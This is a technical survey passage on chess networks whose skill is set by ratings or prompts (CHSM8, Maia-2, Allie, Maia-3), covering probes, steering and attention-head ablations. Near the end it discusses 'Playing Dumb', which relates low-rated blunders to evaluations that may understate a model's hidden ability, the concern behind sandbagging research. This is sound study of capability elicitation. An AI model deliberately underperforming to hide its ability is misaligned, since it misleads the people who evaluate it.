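In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) did play the games. CHSM8 is a chess transformer with 210 million parameters that takes requests such as "trade queens as early as possible". Badanin first trained it to predict moves in 1.07 billion Lichess games in which both players were rated at least 1800, then trained it on about 27 million descriptions of how one player had played a game, each in five lengths. Language models wrote the descriptions from the moves and measured features such as castling, sacrifices and pawn moves. They were not given the players' names or the result.

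The description enters the model through attention in the top six of its twelve layers. As in UniMaia, the description has no effect at the start of this training, but here training also updates the chess network itself. The last stage trained the model to give a game's moves a higher probability with the correct description than with one from another game.

The prompts control style very well. The final model castles queenside in 94% of games when prompted to do so and storm the enemy king with its pawns, up from 13% without a prompt. When prompted to trade queens early, it does so within the first 20 turns in 66% of games, up from 23%.

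Stating a rating in the prompt did not measurably change playing strength. Badanin tested the model from the second stage against Stockfish with eight prompts for strong play and eight for weak play, using 300 games for each prompt. Without a prompt, the model's rating was about 1794. With "play like an 800 rated player", it stayed within the margin of error of that figure, and "play badly on purpose" had no clear effect either. If the model had played at 800, its rating would have dropped by about 1,000 points, and even a few dozen games would have been enough to detect that.

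Badanin's explanation is that every player in the second stage had a rating of at least 2200, so no description was paired with weak play. Results from an earlier version of the model support this. Its training included labels that stated the player's rating, yet it still played at between 1778 and 1839 when asked to play weakly, compared with 1828 without a prompt. It could learn from the labels only how play at 2200 differs from play at higher ratings. GPT-4's filtered games would create a milder form of the same problem.

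Two requests for weak play did lower the model's rating. "Move instantly without thinking and ignore every threat" brought it down to 1605, and "bring your queen out early and push random pawns" to 1637. Badanin points out that these prompts name concrete bad moves. Strong players sometimes bring their queens out early, so the model had learned what the words refer to, and doing it constantly is bad chess. The final model also lost about 150 points when told to attack the king at all costs and sacrifice material. Words can weaken a model that has never learned from weak players, but it then plays like a strong player following bad advice, which probably looks different from a real 1600 player.

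CHSM8 also responds to players' names. In games by 99 top players that were not in its training data, the second-stage model matched 54.7% of their moves without a prompt, 55.0% when prompted to play like a different top player, and 56.2% when given the right name. The names in a grandmaster header may therefore affect play independently of the ratings beside them.

Siu and Istead trained UniMaia on games by players of almost every level but never measured its playing strength. Badanin measured CHSM8's strength over thousands of games, but its training data included no weak players. Having UniMaia play the same matches as CHSM8, with ratings of 800, 1400 and 2000 stated in the prompt, would directly test whether a stated rating can set how well a model plays.

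## Maia-2: rating categories as an input, and what weak play leaves intact

Maia-2, a network that predicts human moves, was trained with the rating as a separate input, which avoids the uncertainties of prompt wording. At low ratings it blunders in many positions where it finds the best move at high ratings. Simple facts about the board can be read from its activations at every rating, including the threats that its weak moves ignore. It is harder to show that the activations still encode the better move at low ratings.

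### Nine networks for nine rating bands

The original Maia was a set of nine networks. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained each one on 12 million Lichess games between players in the same 100-point rating band, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. Each network takes the current position and the previous 12 individual moves, and outputs the most likely human move. It does not search ahead, because even a little search made the predictions worse.

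Chess sites usually create weaker opponents by limiting how far an engine searches. The engine then loses more often, but it doesn't play like a weak person. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested Stockfish at 15 search depths, and even with very shallow searches it matched the moves of 1900-rated players more often than those of 1100-rated players. One version of Leela Chess Zero matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Each Maia network, by contrast, was most accurate for players close to the level it had trained on. Chess-GPT with the skill vector subtracted might resemble either Maia or a weakened Stockfish.

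Because the nine networks were trained separately, a higher-rated network can miss a move that a lower-rated one finds. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a puzzle with a checkmate in one move, which the 1100 network solved and the 1700 network did not. People rarely lose an ability as they improve. In only about 1% of sampled positions with known best moves did the probability of the best move rise steadily from the weakest network to the strongest.

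### One network and eleven rating categories

Maia-2 replaces the nine networks with one of 23 million parameters, about a quarter of their combined size. Tang and colleagues trained it on 169 million rapid games from Lichess and included extra games between players of unequal strength. It sorts ratings into 11 categories: below 1100, nine bands of 100 points, and 2000 or above. It therefore cannot distinguish a player rated 2000 from one rated 2800.

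Each rating category has its own list of 128 numbers, learned during training. For every prediction, Maia-2 looks up one list for the player to move and one for the opponent. A stack of convolutional layers turns the position into eight feature maps, which become eight tokens of 1,024 numbers each. Two attention blocks then combine the tokens, with the two players' lists as additional input.

In attention, every token produces a query and a key, and the match between one token's query and another's key determines how much information passes between them. Maia-2 changes the queries:

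Q* = Q + (e_a ⊕ e_o)W

Here Q is the query computed from the position, e_a and e_o are the lists for the active player and the opponent, ⊕ joins the two lists end to end, and W is a table of learned weights.

For example, take a query of (1, 0) and two tokens with keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying the query by each key gives match scores of 1 and 0, and softmax turns these into weights of 73% and 27%. If a different rating adds (−0.5, 1.5) to the query, the scores become 0.5 and 1.5 and the weights swap. The same position then passes on a different mixture of features. (Real attention also divides the scores by a constant, left out here.)

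When Tang and colleagues removed the attention blocks and attached the rating lists directly to the board features, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 51.8% in a version trained on less data. The full Maia-2 has the highest move-matching accuracy in all three groups of players they tested:

| Players' rating | Maia 1100 | Maia 1500 | Maia 1900 | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1600 | 51.5% | 50.8% | 48.5% | 51.7% |
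| 1600 to 2000 | 49.1% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.2% |
| Over 2000 | 45.9% | 50.8% | 53.2% | 53.9% |

Maia-2's lead is small in the top and bottom rows, but it is much more consistent from one rating to the next. The probability it gives the best move rises steadily with the rating in about 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original Maia. Its average blunder rate falls smoothly as the rating rises.

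Changing only the active player's rating category altered Maia-2's chosen move in up to 22% of positions, compared with at most 6% when only the opponent's category changed. This supports the earlier guess that a player's own level matters far more than the opponent's, at least for a network trained on both.

Maia-2 is no longer the newest model of its kind. The code page, CSSLab's *Maia-2*, recommends Maia-3 for new projects.

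### What move history adds when the rating is known

Unlike the original Maia, Maia-2 receives only the current position from a game. Tang and colleagues chose this to reduce the computation needed for training and to let the model handle puzzles, which often come without a game. A single position gives little evidence of skill. A player who is a queen down has probably blundered, but the position contains no record of how good the earlier moves were. In the sum over skill levels, P(skill | position) stays close to the spread of skill among all players, so Maia-2 has to be given the rating, whereas Chess-GPT can sharpen P(skill | game) with every move.

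Past moves may help for other reasons too. In *Otter*, Tarun Kumar S (2026) tested this with a 15-million-parameter network that also receives both players' rating categories. The network matched 47.61% of human moves when given only the position and the ratings. Adding the last 20 individual moves raised this to 52.85%, and adding the time control and the players' clocks raised it to 55.23%.

Little of the 5.24-point gain seems to come from a better estimate of skill. The lowest and highest categories, below 1100 and from 2000 up, cover a much wider range of players, so extra evidence about skill should help most there. But the gain was 5.16 points in the lowest and 5.26 in the highest, compared with 5.02 to 5.40 in the others. Recent moves also matter much more than older ones. When Tarun Kumar S cut the trained network's history from 20 moves to five, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.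 A blunder 15 moves ago should be about as useful for estimating skill as one just now, but the last few moves are better evidence of a player's current plan or of a threat the opponent has just made.

Tarun Kumar S concludes that using only the current position is the main bottleneck for models like Maia-2. The size of Otter's gain from past moves doesn't establish that, because its position-only version scored 5.64 points below the figure reported for Maia-2, which doesn't use past moves either. Part of that gap comes from the tests, since Maia-2's excludes the first ten individual moves of each game and Otter's includes them. Excluding them would raise Otter's position-only score to about 49.1%, still four points below Maia-2's. Past moves may have partly made up for Otter's weak use of the current position. The original Maia also gained about 3 points when given the previous 12 moves,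 again with the players' level fixed, so some benefit from past moves is fairly certain.

All three versions of Otter include the ratings. A version with past moves but no ratings would have to infer skill from the moves, as Chess-GPT does, and its accuracy would show how much a stated rating adds to the information already in the moves.

### A million positions where the rating decides the move

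Because Maia-2 uses no past moves, an experimenter can change the rating while keeping the rest of the input the same. Chess-GPT's random openings, by contrast, made both the position and the evidence about skill strange. Maia-2 also has no header that the moves could contradict.

*Playing Dumb*, whose team included three people who had worked on Maia-2, used the rating input to study Maia-2's blunders. Maia-2's weights are the same at every rating, so if it finds a move at 2000, the weights are evidently capable of producing it. If it misses that move at 1100, the network might not represent the facts that make the move good, or it might represent them but they have too little effect on its choice.

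The researchers collected positions where Maia-2 chooses an inferior move at low ratings, switches to Stockfish's best move at some higher rating, and does not switch back. They kept those where its move at the lowest rating is a blunder, meaning that it reduces the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points compared with the best move. They calculated the chance of winning from Stockfish's evaluation c, measured in hundredths of a pawn:

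W = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

In a level position, a move that loses about 1.1 pawns lowers W from 50% to 40%, just reaching the threshold. For a player who is five pawns ahead, the move must lose about 1.8 pawns. The researchers selected 1,147,280 positions in which Maia-2 is wrong at the lowest rating and right at the highest.

### Probes for 172 chess concepts

To measure what the network represents, the researchers wrote programs that check a position for 172 chess concepts. Of these, 128 concern single squares, such as whether the enemy has a piece on e5 with more attackers than defenders. The others cover forks, pins, danger to the king or queen, and features such as open files and the bishop pair. All depend only on the current board, so a program can label each position without judging which moves are good. In 93.6% of the collected positions, Maia-2's low-rating move fails to deal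 with at least one concept that its high-rating move deals with successfully.

The researchers then trained linear probes to detect each concept from the activations after each attention block, averaged over the eight tokens. They used equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so guessing would score 50%. The probes' average accuracy was 96.0% after the first block and 95.9% after the second. Accuracy hardly changed with the rating, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points across the 11 ratings for a typical concept.

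Training a separate probe at each rating could hide a change in how the network stores a concept, because each probe would adapt to the activations at its own rating. So the researchers also tested probes at ratings the probes had not been trained on. Probes trained at the highest rating were about 93% accurate on activations from the lowest, and probes trained at the lowest were about 94.5% accurate on activations from the highest. The rating changes the activations somewhat, but the directions that represent the concepts stay nearly the same.

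Maia-2's design makes some of this stability likely. The ratings affect only the attention blocks, so the convolutional layers compute the same features for a beginner as for a master. Each attention block then adds its update to the residual stream, where earlier information stays unless an update cancels it. Running the same probes on the output of the convolutional layers would show how much of the 96% was present before the rating had any effect. The concepts might be less stable in a network that receives the rating at the start.

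Other kinds of chess knowledge vary with the rating. In their original paper, Tang and colleagues used linear probes to predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position. The predictions improved as they raised the rating given to Maia-2, while the accuracy of probes for the bishop pair and for a chance to capture the queen stayed level. The evaluation probes also did worse after the attention blocks than before them, which Tang and colleagues suggest may be an adjustment for human error. *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* likewise reports that many concepts become easier to detect at higher skill levels in networks trained to imitate people.

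These results are consistent with the 172 flat probes, because simple facts, such as whether a knight has more attackers than defenders, are different from an overall evaluation of who stands better. At a low rating, Maia-2's activations seem to retain the simple facts but become a poorer guide to the overall evaluation. That decline could partly explain why it blunders.

### Retraining only the output layer

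A network that represents a threat may not have computed the right response to it. The next experiment tested whether the activations at low ratings could be used to choose better moves. Maia-2's last layer is linear and turns 1,024 activations into a score for every possible move. It contains 8.2% of the parameters and is the same for all ratings. The researchers froze everything before this layer and retrained it to choose the best move at all 11 ratings. Because the activations could not change, any improvement had to come from how the layer used them.

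They trained a separate output layer for each concept. A position qualified if the concept was present, the best move dealt with it, and the lowest-rating move ignored it and blundered. This left 71 concepts with at least 500 positions each. The table gives the share of best moves on positions held back from training, along with results from a second method, steering, explained below:

| Maia-2's rating | Unmodified | Output layer retrained | Concept features amplified | Random features amplified |
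|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 82.8% | 42.7% | 16.3% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 85.4% | 57.3% | 45.6% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 87.0% | 69.8% | 62.9% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 88.3% | 81.9% | 78.1% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 91.2% | 90.7% | 89.4% |

The lowest band combines two categories. Maia-2 is always wrong in the lower one by design, so its 14.4% accuracy in the band comes entirely from the 1100–1199 category, where it is right about 29% of the time. With the retrained layer, accuracy is nearly level across ratings. At the ratings where Maia-2 used to choose the wrong move, its blunder rate fell from 52.5% to 8.0%.

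### Could the new layer be learning chess?

The retrained layer was trained on many examples of best moves, so it might have learned some chess itself. The same concern applies to a probe powerful enough to compute its answer from raw information about the moves. A single linear layer cannot search ahead or combine features in complicated ways, but it can still learn a great deal with about 1.9 million adjustable weights.

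To test whether the output layers had improved play in general, the researchers applied each one to positions selected for the other concepts. From the second rating band upwards, the layers did worse on average than unmodified Maia-2. The researchers also trained new layers using only activations from the highest rating, then applied them at every rating. Accuracy in the lowest band was 80.0%, close to the 82.8% from training at all ratings, so the improvement didn't depend on training with the correct answers for low-rating activations.

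Neither test rules out a simpler explanation, which comes from how the positions were chosen. Suppose the concept is a poorly defended enemy piece on e5. The best move in each chosen position has to deal with the concept, so it captures on e5 in nearly every training example. The output layer could do well by adding a constant to the score of every move that lands on e5, regardless of the rest of the board.

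Adding a small constant to one move's score can change which move is most likely. If Maia-2 at a low rating gives 45% to a blunder, 30% to a capture on e5 and 25% to everything else, adding 0.7 to the capture's score doubles its weight, which raises its probability to 46% and lowers the blunder's to 35%. The layer has learned only that captures on e5 tend to be right in this set of positions.

A layer that learned such a constant would pass both tests, because it would do badly on positions about another square and would still work at the lowest rating after being trained at the highest. Maia-2 already chooses the right move in all of these positions at the highest rating, but training there would still favour the constant, because making correct answers more probable lowers the loss. It is unclear how many of the 71 concepts allow this shortcut, but at least 27 must concern single squares,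 since only 44 of the original 172 do not.

Two tests could check this, but the paper reports neither. The first would retrain only the constants, one for each move, and leave the other weights unchanged. If accuracy still rose to about 80%, the gain would not depend on the layer using the activations any better than before. The second would use positions where the piece on e5 is poorly defended but capturing it is not the best move, and count how often the new layer still outputs that capture.

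The shortcut would weaken the result but not eliminate it. A modest constant helps only if the right move already has a fairly high score at the low rating, so the activations must still favour it over most other moves. That is a much weaker claim than the one readers could easily take from the 82.8%, that the activations single out the best move in each position.

### Amplifying concepts with a sparse autoencoder

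The researchers' second method leaves the output layer alone. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. From an activation vector x it computes features h and then a reconstruction x̂:

h = f(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d h + b_d

The W's and b's are learned weights and constants, and f sets any feature below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty for each active feature. Researchers hope that single features will then correspond to recognizable properties. Chess is convenient for testing this because a program can label those properties exactly, so *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning* (2024) tested sparse autoencoders on a transcript-reading chess model that Karvonen supplied.

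For Maia-2, the researchers trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the second attention block's last update to the residual stream. For each concept, they ranked the features by how well they separated positions with the concept from those without it. They then multiplied the top few by a factor between 2 and 20, converted the features back into activations, and let Maia-2 finish its prediction. They chose the number of features and the factor on training positions and measured the results on other positions.

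This raised accuracy in the lowest band from 14.4% to 42.7%, whereas amplifying randomly chosen features gave 16.3%. Steering changed the concept probes' accuracy by less than one percentage point on average.

Steering recovers less than retraining, but I find it the more convincing evidence. Maia-2's own output layer picks the moves, and the researchers fitted only two numbers per concept and rating instead of nearly two million weights. If strengthening an existing signal makes this layer pick the right move, the network already connected the signal to the move. At low ratings, the signal apparently has too little influence to determine the move.

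The random control is weaker than it looks, however, because most of the 16,384 features are zero in any one position, and multiplying zero by 20 leaves zero. A random choice of features will therefore often change very little. A stricter comparison would amplify features that are active in the same positions but belong to a different concept, like the placebo directions suggested earlier for Chess-GPT. The steering test also shares the problem of selected positions. Amplifying a feature for a weak piece on e5 might encourage captures there even when they are mistakes, but only the successes would show up in these test positions.

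### How far the result reaches

There is good evidence that the model retains the facts described by the 172 concepts, all of which can be read from a static position. Strong play also requires calculating several moves ahead and making long-term judgements, which *Playing Dumb* leaves to future work. If a blunder at 1100 comes from failing to foresee a reply three moves later, the flat probe results do little to explain it.

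*Playing Dumb* also uses a narrow selection of positions. In tests by Tang and colleagues, Maia-2 switched once from a worse move to the best one as the rating input rose in about 22% of positions, and *Playing Dumb* uses only the positions of this type where the worse move is a blunder. In many other positions, Maia-2 misses the best move even at the highest rating. Retraining the output layer on those would be a different test, because there is no evidence that the network can find the move. *Playing Dumb* also doesn't test the modified networks in whole games. The retrained layers probably wouldn't make Maia-2 a stronger player, since each one tends to do worse outside its own concept.

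The experiments also don't show how a low rating produces weak moves in the unmodified network. The output layer receives no rating, so the cause must lie in the attention blocks, even though changing the output layer can compensate for it. Some evidence of what changes comes from *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026), which found that later layers in Maia-3 contribute more to the choice of a move as the rating input goes up.

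*Playing Dumb* suggests that people who test AI models vary the instructions and the role given to the model, and try small interventions on its internals, because a score obtained under one set of conditions may understate the model's ability. This is plainly true of Maia-2, which blunders at a rating of 1100 because it learned to predict players who blunder, and plays better when the rating is raised. The paper does not claim that language models use the same mechanism, or that weak answers are a sign of deliberate concealment.

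A language model told to answer as a novice may never have been trained on examples labelled by skill, as Maia-2 was. One would have to show that the instruction changes the model's level before asking what it retains when it plays weakly. Asking CHSM8 for 800-rated play did not change its level.

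## Allie and Maia-3: rating as a point on a learned line

Two other human-move models, Allie and Maia-3, replace Maia-2's 11 rating categories with points on a straight line between two learned vectors, so every rating gets its own input. This input made Allie play at about the level of most of its human opponents, but Allie was much weaker than the strongest ones until it could also search ahead. One study has used Maia-3's line to find which parts of the network matter more as the rating goes up.

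### A rating between two learned vectors

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess With a Bit of Search*, trained Allie much like a language model. (This first author is not the Zhang of *Transcendence*.) Each of the 1,968 possible moves is one token, and a game is a sequence of tokens. The network has 355 million parameters and was trained on 91 million Lichess blitz games, with roughly equal numbers from each 100-point rating band. It predicts the next move, how long a person would think before making it, and who will win.

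Two extra tokens at the start of each game give the players' ratings. A separate token for every rating would have left few games to learn each one from, and nothing would have told the network that 1500 and 1505 are almost the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the network learn only two rating vectors, e_weak for a rating of 500 and e_strong for 3000, and mixed them for any rating k:

e_k = γ·e_weak + (1 − γ)·e_strong, with γ = (3000 − k)/2500

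For a player rated 1500, γ is 1500/2500, or 0.6, so the token is 60% e_weak and 40% e_strong. For a player rated 1900, γ is 0.44. The difference between the two tokens is

e_1900 − e_1500 = (0.44 − 0.6)·e_weak + (0.56 − 0.4)·e_strong = 0.16(e_strong − e_weak)

Raising the rating from 2100 to 2500 adds the same vector, because every 400-point increase lowers γ by 0.16. For example, if e_weak were (1, 0) and e_strong were (0, 2), the token for 1500 would be (0.6, 0.8) and the token for 1900 would be (0.44, 1.12). Every further 400 points would add (−0.16, 0.32).

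Every training game helps to fit both ends of the line, so Allie can form an input for 2750 even if few of those games involved players with exactly that rating. But equal steps along the line might not change the moves equally, because the layers that process the token are nonlinear. Going from 800 to 900 could change the moves a lot, while going from 2300 to 2400 could hardly change them.

### The built-in line and the skill vector

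The same formula can be written as

e_k = e_weak + ((k − 500)/2500)·(e_strong − e_weak)

This is Karvonen's steering formula, x' = x + αp, where the vector p is e_strong − e_weak and the rating sets the scale α. In both, a single number determines how far to move along a fixed direction.

Each point on Allie's scale corresponds to a rating, because every training game included the players' ratings and the network learned which moves go with each one. Karvonen had to find Chess-GPT's skill direction after training, by comparing average activations in strong and weak players' games. The setting α = 0.1 doesn't correspond to a rating, so Karvonen needed thousands of games against Stockfish to measure how much it changed the model's strength.

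The two vectors also enter the model at different points. Allie's rating tokens come before the first move, so every layer can use them. Karvonen's strengthening vector enters the larger Chess-GPT only from layer 12, after the model has formed some estimate of skill from the moves. The vector works against that estimate, while Allie's rating is more like an accurate game header, which the moves can still outweigh.

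Allie would therefore suit the test suggested earlier for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, in which a high and a low rating are compared after the same random openings, though Zhang and colleagues did not run it. Losing track of the board should be a minor problem, since Allie's most likely move was legal in 99.9% of positions from games of random moves (96.6% when the player was in check).

### Games against 2,412 people

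Over several weeks, four versions of Allie and the original Maia played 7,483 blitz games on Lichess against 2,412 people, in a test of whether Allie plays at the level it is set to. The opponents' ratings came from the same pool as the ratings in Allie's training data, so the test did not require comparing Lichess ratings with engine ratings.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the games into groups by the human player's rating, each 200 points wide, and calculated a skill calibration error for each group B:

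SCE(B) = |SystemElo(B) − HumanElo(B)|

HumanElo is the average rating of the people in the group. SystemElo is the program's performance rating against them, calculated from FIDE's table. For example, a program that scores 75% against players averaging 1500 has a performance rating of 1693, so its error is 193 points. A perfectly calibrated program would score 50% in every group.

| Program | Mean error | Largest error | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
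|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, network nearest to the opponent's rating | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, no search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, no search, top move, always set to 2500 | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, same amount of search for every move | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

Without search, Allie played roughly evenly with players rated below 2100 but scored 11.1% against players above 2400. Although it was set to a rating of about 2500 in these games, it performed no better than the nearest Maia network, which was trained only on games by players rated below 2000.

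Chance cannot explain a shortfall of 364 points. If the games were spread evenly over the five programs and eight rating groups, each program would have about 190 games in each group. The standard error would then be about 25 rating points for a program scoring near 50%, and 40 for one scoring 11%. Strong players may have been scarcer than that, but the shortfall is about nine times the larger of these errors. Chance does inflate the mean errors, because they average absolute values, so deviations in opposite directions don't cancel. Even a perfectly calibrated program would have a mean error of about 20 points with groups of this size, so adaptive search, at 49, has little room for improvement.

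### Why a rating of 2500 was not enough

One possible cause is that the basic version of Allie samples its moves at a temperature of 1, so each move carries a small risk of a blunder, and these risks add up over a game. If 2% of its moves were blunders that a very strong player would not make, Allie would make at least one in 55% of 40-move games. If the rate were 0.5%, it would do so in 18% of them.

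Zhang and colleagues also ran a version that always played the likeliest move and always had its rating set to 2500. It performed at 2260 against 2500-rated players, which is 124 points better than sampling but still 240 points short. Sampling therefore seems to account for about a third of the gap. (This version's 1799 against weak players says little about its strength. It won nearly every game, and FIDE's table converts a score of 99% into a difference of 677 points, so a far stronger program would have got a similar figure. Its mean error is large because it made no attempt to match its opponents.)

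Search closed the rest of the gap. Allie used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of likely moves and replies, estimates who would win from the positions they lead to, and gives more attention to the promising ones. The result is a compromise between winning and playing like a person. With enough search, it approaches the probabilities π that maximize

Σ Q(a)·π(a) − λ·KL(π ‖ p)

where Q(a) is the estimated value of move a, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, p is the network's original prediction of what a person would play, and KL measures how far π departs from p. The solution multiplies each original probability by e^(Q(a)/λ) and rescales so that the total is one. Suppose the network gives 60% to a blunder worth −0.4 and 40% to a good move worth 0.2, and λ is 0.5. The good move's odds rise by a factor of e^(0.6/0.5), or 3.3, and its probability goes from 40% to 69%.

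One version of Allie explored 50 continuations before every move. The adaptive version set the number by multiplying the predicted human thinking time by a constant, chosen to keep the average at 50. If a prediction of 5 seconds gave 50 continuations, a prediction of 1 second would give 10 and a prediction of 20 seconds would give 200. With the same average number of continuations, the adaptive version raised Allie's performance rating against 2500-rated players from 2318 to 2528.

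Allie used the same network weights and received the same rating with and without search. At a setting of 2500, it was meant to predict the play of a 2500-rated player, but a single pass through the network could not work out many of the moves that such a player would find. Chess-GPT had the opposite problem after random openings. It played below its ability, and adding a skill vector improved its play. A rating input can bring out only the play that a network has learned to produce, so it works better for setting an ordinary level than a very high one.

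Search added only about 60 points to Allie's strength against 1100-rated players, compared with about 390 against 2500-rated ones. One likely reason is that Allie takes the players' ratings into account when it predicts the winner. Losing a knight decides fewer games between players rated 1100 than between players rated 2500, so at 1100 the values of a good move and a blunder are closer together, and search changes the move probabilities less. With search, Allie was still nearly 100 points too strong for the weakest opponents.

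Part of the shortfall may also come from Allie's own mistakes. As with Chess-GPT, these become evidence of weak play and could lead it to predict more mistakes. One player rated 1640 wrote that Allie "got weaker and sort of 'demotivated' as she was losing". This could also be good imitation, since people play worse in losing positions too. One could test this by comparing how often Allie and people of the stated rating blunder again after their first blunder.

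Allie matched 55.7% of human moves without search and 55.9% with it, even though the two versions differed by almost 400 points against the strongest players. Move-matching accuracy treats a harmless mismatch the same as one that loses the queen. It also scores only the model's most likely move, although Allie samples its moves in actual games. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a model such as Allie or UniMaia plays at the rating it is given.

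All these games were blitz, and the players knew they were playing a program. The project's code page, ippolito-cmu's *Allie the Chess Bot*, describes Allie's successor as significantly better and able to play at every time control.

### Maia-3 and the Chessformer

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced a transformer whose 64 tokens are the squares of the board rather than moves, and used it to train Maia-3. Each token encodes which piece stands on its square now and which stood there in each of the seven previous positions.

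A Chessformer adds two scores to compute attention. The first is the usual one, which depends on how well two tokens match. The second depends on the whole position and reflects how pieces move. In one example with a white rook on c1, the first score highlights important pieces, and the second highlights squares that a rook could reach from c1. Together they direct the rook's attention to a pinned black knight on c5.

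Maia-3's rating input is nearly the same as Allie's:

e_k = γ·e_weak + (1 − γ)·e_strong, with γ = (5000 − k)/5000

The ends of the line now stand for ratings of 0 and 5000, so 400 points add 0.08(e_strong − e_weak). Training sets the length of the vectors, so the smaller coefficient doesn't imply a weaker effect. Every square's token includes two 128-number rating vectors, one for the player to move and one for the opponent. Monroe and colleagues point out that entering each rating as a plain number would not have reduced the network's capacity. The 128 numbers can vary only along one line, and the network's first layer could learn the same response to a single number. The researchers kept the vectors partly because they could later represent an individual player's style.

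The largest Maia-3 has 79 million parameters and matches 57.1% of human moves on Allie's test positions, compared with 55.9% for Allie with search and 52.0% for Maia-2. A version with 5 million parameters reaches 55.4%. Maia-3 improves on Allie without search most for strong players, by up to 5 percentage points. Monroe and colleagues suggest that weaker players are too inconsistent for any model to match much more than half of their moves.

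Past positions, by contrast, help most with weak players. Adding the last seven raised the accuracy of the 5-million-parameter version from 54.0% to 55.4%, and going back 31 positions didn't help further. The gain could come partly from a better estimate of skill, since a few recent moves may show that a player is having a bad game. Otter's results don't point to this explanation, because the benefit was about equal at all ratings.

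Maia-3's results for strong players also suggest that networks without search need not share Allie's shortfall. Transformers trained on the judgements of a strong engine have reached grandmaster strength without looking ahead. But Monroe and colleagues report no games between Maia-3 and people, so its calibration is unknown. The developers' site, Maia Chess, offers ratings from 600 to 2600, and a study like Allie's could check whether the model plays at 2500 when a user asks for that rating.

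### Removing 128 attention heads at 19 ratings

Maia-3 uses the same weights at every rating, so an experimenter can test which parts of the network have more influence at high ratings. Litman did this in September 2026 with the 23-million-parameter version, which has 8 layers of 16 attention heads. The main test used forks in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once. The king has to escape, so the opponent loses the queen.

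For each position, Litman subtracted one head's output from the residual stream, ran the rest of the network, and recorded how much the forking move's raw score, or logit, changed. Doing this for all 128 heads at 19 ratings, from 700 to 2500, takes 2,432 altered runs per position. Litman used 500 positions for each of four kinds of forking piece.

The causal center of mass summarizes the results as an average depth. Let m_ℓ be the sum of the absolute changes caused by removing each head in layer ℓ, with the layers numbered from 0 to 7:

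center of mass = Σ ℓ·m_ℓ / Σ m_ℓ

If layers 2 and 5 each have a total effect of 1 and the other layers have none, the center of mass is 3.5. If the effect of layer 5 grows to 3, the center of mass rises to (2 × 1 + 5 × 3)/4, or 4.25, even though the effect of layer 2 has not changed.

For all four pieces, the center moved deeper at every one of the 18 steps in rating. The fork columns below cover only positions in which the fork was Maia-3's first choice at every rating:

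| Forking piece | Positions | Fork, 700 to 2500 | Fork, 700 to 1100 only | Best other move, 700 to 2500 | Blunder, 700 to 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 261 | +0.52 | +0.36 | +0.22 | +0.21 |
| Bishop | 243 | +0.55 | +0.26 | +0.23 | +0.25 |
| Knight | 368 | +0.88 | +0.50 | +0.29 | +0.32 |
| Rook | 238 | +0.52 | +0.29 | +0.26 | +0.22 |

These shifts are between half a layer and nearly a full layer in an eight-layer network. Shuffling the rating labels within each position 1,000 times showed that chance would very rarely produce them (p < 0.001). The network responds nonlinearly to rating, since about half or more of each shift comes from the first 400 of the 1,800 rating points, even though every step adds the same vector to the input.

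Longer calculations do not seem to cause the shift. In a separate set of puzzles, Litman measured how much further the winning move's center shifted than that of the best other move. The extra shift was 0.15 layers for a checkmate in one move, 0.10 for two and 0.12 for three, with overlapping margins of error. It was 0.51 for knight forks. The model's layers do not correspond to successive moves in the game, so a shift to deeper layers is not the same as planning further ahead, which people do as they gain expertise.

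### Confidence and the choice of measure

Maia-3 gives strong moves a higher probability at high ratings, so the shift to deeper layers might only reflect growing confidence in the fork. Litman checked this with moves that lose probability as the rating rises. The probability of the best move other than the fork fell from about 14% to between 6% and 9%, and blunders that leave a piece for the opponent to take also became less likely. Both still shifted deeper, by 0.2 to 0.3 layers. This rules out a simple link between depth and a move's probability, but it also means that around half of the shift for pawn, bishop and rook forks may have little to do with forks.

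Another form of confidence could still be responsible, since Maia-3 may both favour good moves and reject bad ones more strongly at a high rating. The center of mass uses absolute changes, so a late head that lowers a blunder's score counts the same as one that raises a fork's score. Reporting increases and decreases separately would show whether late heads increasingly reject the blunders.

The second control tested whether the result depends on removing heads. Litman used a technique called the logit lens, taking the residual stream at 18 points in the unmodified network and converting each one into move scores as if it were the final output. At higher ratings, the fork's score passed 75% of its final value later in the network, with only small exceptions.

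This agrees with the first measure, but the two are not fully independent. Suppose a fork's score reaches 6 by layer 5 and the last two layers add 1. The final score is 7, and 75% of that is 5.25, which the score had already passed by layer 5. If the last two layers add 4 instead, the final score is 10 and the threshold is 7.5, which the score passes only near the end. The earlier layers contribute 6 in both cases. The second measure therefore confirms that late layers add more at high ratings, but it doesn't show that the network recognizes the fork any later.

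### Constant early heads and growing late ones

The behaviour of individual heads supports the same conclusion. Head 8 in layer 2 contributes about the same amount to forks at every rating, for all four pieces. Head 2 in layer 5 and head 12 in layer 7 contribute four to eight times as much to knight forks at 2500 as at 700. At 2500, these two heads together account for 30% of the total effect, compared with less than 2% if it were split evenly among all 128 heads.

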